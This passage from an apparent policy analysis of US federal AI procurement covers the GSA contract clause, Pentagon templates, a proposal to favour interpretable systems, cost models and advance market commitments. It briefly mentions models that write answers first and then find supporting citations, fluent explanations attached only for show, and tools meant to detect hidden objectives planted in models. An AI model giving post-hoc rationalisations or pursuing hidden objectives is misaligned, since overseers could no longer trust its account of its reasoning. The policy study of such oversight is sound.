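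The clause comes closer than the OMB memos to requiring vendors to show how a system reached an output. Vendors must provide "commercially reasonable means" for people to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did. If the system reasons in steps, looks up documents or acts as an agent, the vendor must provide a summary of the steps it records, including in an audit trail. But MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause specifically excludes any explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

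A summary of recorded steps can still be useful. A good summary would show the search in the earlier example, where an agent refused housing benefit after retrieving the wrong woman's tax record. But a vendor whose system records fewer steps has less to summarise, and it isn't clear how much a vendor must record to provide "commercially reasonable" traceability. If developers adopt latent reasoning, there may be few readable steps to record.

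Vendors must also give notice of changes, which helps because test results apply only to the version tested. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists a 30-day notice period before a vendor adds or replaces a model. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), vendors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less truthful. The government can also run its own automated tests for these problems.

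GSA's March draft would have gone further by making vendors disclose their training methods and the system's limitations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). By June, GSA had added an exception for trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Will (2026) notes in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the final version still lets the government request documentation and testing methods.

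### Vendors' objections

The June draft drew more than 75 comments, many from companies that sell products built on someone else's model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A trade coalition added that contractors in this position can't force developers to disclose intermediate steps as fully as the draft required.

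This is a serious objection to any rule about a model's internals, because a reseller can't inspect weights that the developer keeps private. But it is a reason to put the duty on developers rather than drop it. GSA partly accepted the objection, and its final clause passes duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor may still have to answer for a model it doesn't control.

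Nvidia objected that the developer of a downloadable model may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called the draft's obligations for these developers unworkable. In the final clause, GSA exempted models from its requirements on foreign control if their developers publish the weights, code and data, but not if they publish only the weights.

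That distinction may make sense for security, but it could work against interpretability. Researchers can study a model's internals once its weights are public, even if the training data stay secret. In a letter that Nvidia cited, more than 230 companies argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If the clause leads agencies to avoid models with public weights, they will use systems that fewer people can inspect.

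### The Pentagon's templates

On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance for applying M-26-04 to its own contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates that make up the guidance. Officials use one to choose which disclosures they need, another to tell bidders what to submit, and the third to write the duties into the contract. The disclosures are essentially those in M-26-04, so they don't cover the model's internal workings.

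Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon treats the requirements as material, so it has grounds to act if a contractor refuses to correct a violation. Its component organisations can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

OMB's three memos don't bind national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to them where practicable. National security systems are among those the Federation of American Scientists most wants to be interpretable. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal to place new reporting requirements on large AI contractors. These requirements could help fill the gap if the Pentagon chose to ask about internal inspections.

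The Pentagon would need people who can judge the answers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the group supporting responsible AI across the department had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

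### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

According to the 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo, AI companies expect to need 5 to 10 years to understand their models' internals reliably, while some experts expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. The government may therefore have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind rivals. The memo makes three recommendations to reduce that risk.

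The White House's science council would make interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research, and OMB would tell agencies to reflect this in their budget requests. Congress could then fund grants and prizes, and offer tax credits to companies that do the research and businesses that adopt interpretable AI. The White House's AI Action Plan has since called for a similar priority.

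Under joint testing agreements, agencies would work with AI companies and interpretability groups on systems meant for high-stakes uses. Government experts, who know more about national security threats, would help attack a system to find its weaknesses. Interpretability researchers would look for the causes inside the system and try to fix them. They might correct outdated facts, remove dangerous knowledge, or block prompts that bypass safeguards.

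Shone and Dunlap's results on "unlearning" suggest that removing knowledge from a model will be difficult, so joint testing might at first be most useful for checking whether a developer's fix has worked. An agreement could also give researchers access to the weights without requiring the company to publish them.

Under a procurement preference, agencies buying advanced AI for high-stakes work would favour the more interpretable system. They would count the risks of not understanding a system as part of its cost, so a more interpretable system could win the contract despite a higher price.

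### Putting a price on opacity

Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $10 million or an interpretable one for $11 million, and will use it for three years. Each system has a 5% chance per year of a failure that would cost $20 million. The expected loss for either system is 3 × 5% × $20 million, or $3.0 million, which brings the expected total cost of the opaque system to $13.0 million.

If interpretability lets the agency prevent half the expected loss, the interpretable system costs $11 million plus $1.5 million, for a total of $12.5 million. It is then the better purchase despite its higher price. To justify the extra $1 million, it has to prevent at least a third of the $3.0 million. Fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

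| Assumptions | Opaque system | Interpretable system |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability prevents half the loss | $13.0m | $12.5m |
| It prevents a quarter | $13.0m | $13.25m |
| It prevents half, but the agency pays $250,000 a year for staff to inspect the system | $13.0m | $13.25m |
| It prevents half, but the interpretable system would otherwise fail more often (7% a year) | $13.0m | $13.1m |
| It prevents half, but the agency counts only $8m of each failure | $11.2m | $11.6m |

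The last row could apply when most of the damage falls on the public. If a faulty system wrongly refuses benefits, the agency may pay to correct the cases, while families go months without income. An agency that counts only its own losses will undervalue interpretability, as a company that sells risk scores might. The budget office could fix this by telling agencies to include losses to the public.

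Such a preference has the most effect when failures are very expensive. If a failure would cost $200 million, the expected loss is $30 million, and reducing that loss by 4% would justify the extra $1 million. Almost no premium would be worthwhile for a chatbot that answers questions about office hours.

The share of the loss that interpretability prevents is the hardest number to find. The Federation of American Scientists memo accepts that no ranking of systems by interpretability exists. It suggests requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing, but acknowledges that this might not be enough to produce a ranking. Even a good ranking wouldn't give the agency this share, because it wouldn't measure how many failures a system's interpretability prevents.

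An agency could estimate the number for itself during the tests that M-25-22 already requires. It might plant 30 faults in the interpretable system, such as a rule that ignores one kind of income, and see how many its staff find. If they find 15, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about one-third to two-thirds. If staff can fix every fault they find, the low end of this range is the break-even point. With 100 planted faults and 50 found, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

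The staff must also test the opaque system, because ordinary testing will catch some of its faults. If testing prevents 20% of the opaque system's expected loss, that system's total cost falls to $12.4 million. The interpretable system would then cost more, even though its staff can still prevent half of its expected loss.

### Gaming and the advantage to large vendors

Without a test like this, vendors could win the preference by adding features that only look like interpretability. M-26-04 lets agencies ask about products that cite sources for their answers. Citations help users check facts, but a model can write an answer first and find a supporting source afterwards. A vendor could also attach a fluent explanation to every output, and officials comparing demonstrations might prefer that explanation to a more accurate but less polished one.

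*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, objects that "model objectivity" became a primary standard for purchases even though the strategy didn't define it. If agencies adopted "interpretability" as a standard without defining it, each contracting officer would have to invent a definition, and a losing bidder could reasonably complain that the choice was arbitrary.

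Paperwork tends to favour large vendors because much of its cost doesn't depend on the size of the contract. If a vendor must spend $300,000 on documents and tests, that is 3% of a $10 million contract but 30% of a $1 million one. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's broad wording could deter smaller and less traditional contractors.

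The Federation of American Scientists memo could add to this advantage because it proposes ranking companies' interpretability *efforts*. The largest developers would probably score well, since they have research teams and publish impressive studies, even though their frontier models remain mostly opaque. A small firm selling a 20-rule model that any caseworker can follow might have no interpretability research to report. Agencies should therefore score what their own staff can do with the product, and GSA could pay for the tests so that small firms can afford to compete.

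### Whether federal demand is large enough

A vendor will change a product for federal buyers only if the extra income from them covers the cost. Suppose a more interpretable design would cost a vendor 2% of its total revenue and its other customers wouldn't pay extra for that design. If the government provides 30% of that revenue, it would have to pay about 7% more to cover the cost (2 ÷ 30). If the government provides 3%, it would have to pay about 67% more.

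The preference is therefore most likely to work for products sold mainly to governments, such as software for deciding benefit claims or screening travellers. Developers of frontier models sell the same models to businesses and consumers around the world, so federal agencies have less influence over their design. Agencies would have even less influence over a change as expensive as OpenAI's sparse training.

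A recent dispute also suggests that federal leverage has limits. According to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a critical essay on military AI, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for lethal autonomous systems. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and removed its products from national security systems. By October, Anthropic was seeking a rehearing before the full federal appeals court in Washington, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models rather than how Anthropic built them, but the threat of losing Pentagon business didn't make the company accept the terms.

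Federal buyers have a better chance of obtaining things that developers can easily provide without retraining their models, such as fuller logs, published system prompts, or access for outside inspectors. Developers can offer most of these to federal customers alone.

### Advance market commitments

The Federation of American Scientists memo also lists advance market commitments as a way to fund research, but gives no design or budget for one. In such a commitment, the buyer promises in advance to pay a set price for a product that meets its specification. The developer bears the risk of failure, as in a prize competition, but earns money only when customers take the product.

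The best-known example concerned vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help supply poor countries. It worked as follows:

1. Manufacturers agreed to supply a fixed number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
2. For the early doses, the fund paid another $3.50, so the manufacturer received up to $7.
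3. Each manufacturer's share of the fund matched its share of the target, which was 200 million doses a year.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, could therefore receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That covered the extra $3.50 per dose on about 64 million doses, roughly the first fifth of its ten-year supply. GSK and Pfizer each made this commitment in 2010. The economist Michael Kremer and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the programme had helped immunise more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

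The programme is weaker evidence that a commitment can produce an invention. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in late-stage development when it began, so its main effect was probably to persuade the companies to build more manufacturing capacity. Nobody is as close to building an interpretable frontier model.

The vaccine was also much easier to specify than an interpretable language model. It had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious cases in the target region, including three named strains, and pass the World Health Organization's checks on quality and safety. Laboratories could measure whether children produced antibodies, but no comparable test can establish that people understand a language model.

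A second difficulty with committing to buy an interpretable frontier model is that the standard for capability keeps rising. If the specification required the abilities of today's best models, the government might have to buy an outdated product in five years. If it required the abilities of the best models at the time of delivery, developers couldn't know in advance what they had to build.

The government could specify a narrower product, such as a model that helps decide whether people qualify for a particular benefit. The specification might require:

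- no more than 20 rules, so that a caseworker can work out any result by hand
- accuracy within one percentage point of the best black box, on recent cases that bidders haven't seen
- no large loss of accuracy for any major group of applicants

The government could then pay the developer $500,000 for each of the first 40 agencies to adopt the model, up to $20 million. This would partly address Rudin's complaint that nobody makes much money from a simple model that others can copy. It would also be less likely than a prize to reward a useless model, because the developer would earn little if agencies didn't want it.

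For frontier models, an inspection tool would be easier to specify than an interpretable model. The government could promise to pay for each inspection by a tool that finds, say, 80% of the hidden objectives that independent testers plant, with few false alarms. Paying per inspection would give the tool's developer a reason to keep it working on new models. The promise would have to be a binding contract with money set aside, since the budget office can replace a memo at any time. The contract would also have to provide access to the models' weights, which M-26-04 currently tells agencies to avoid demanding.
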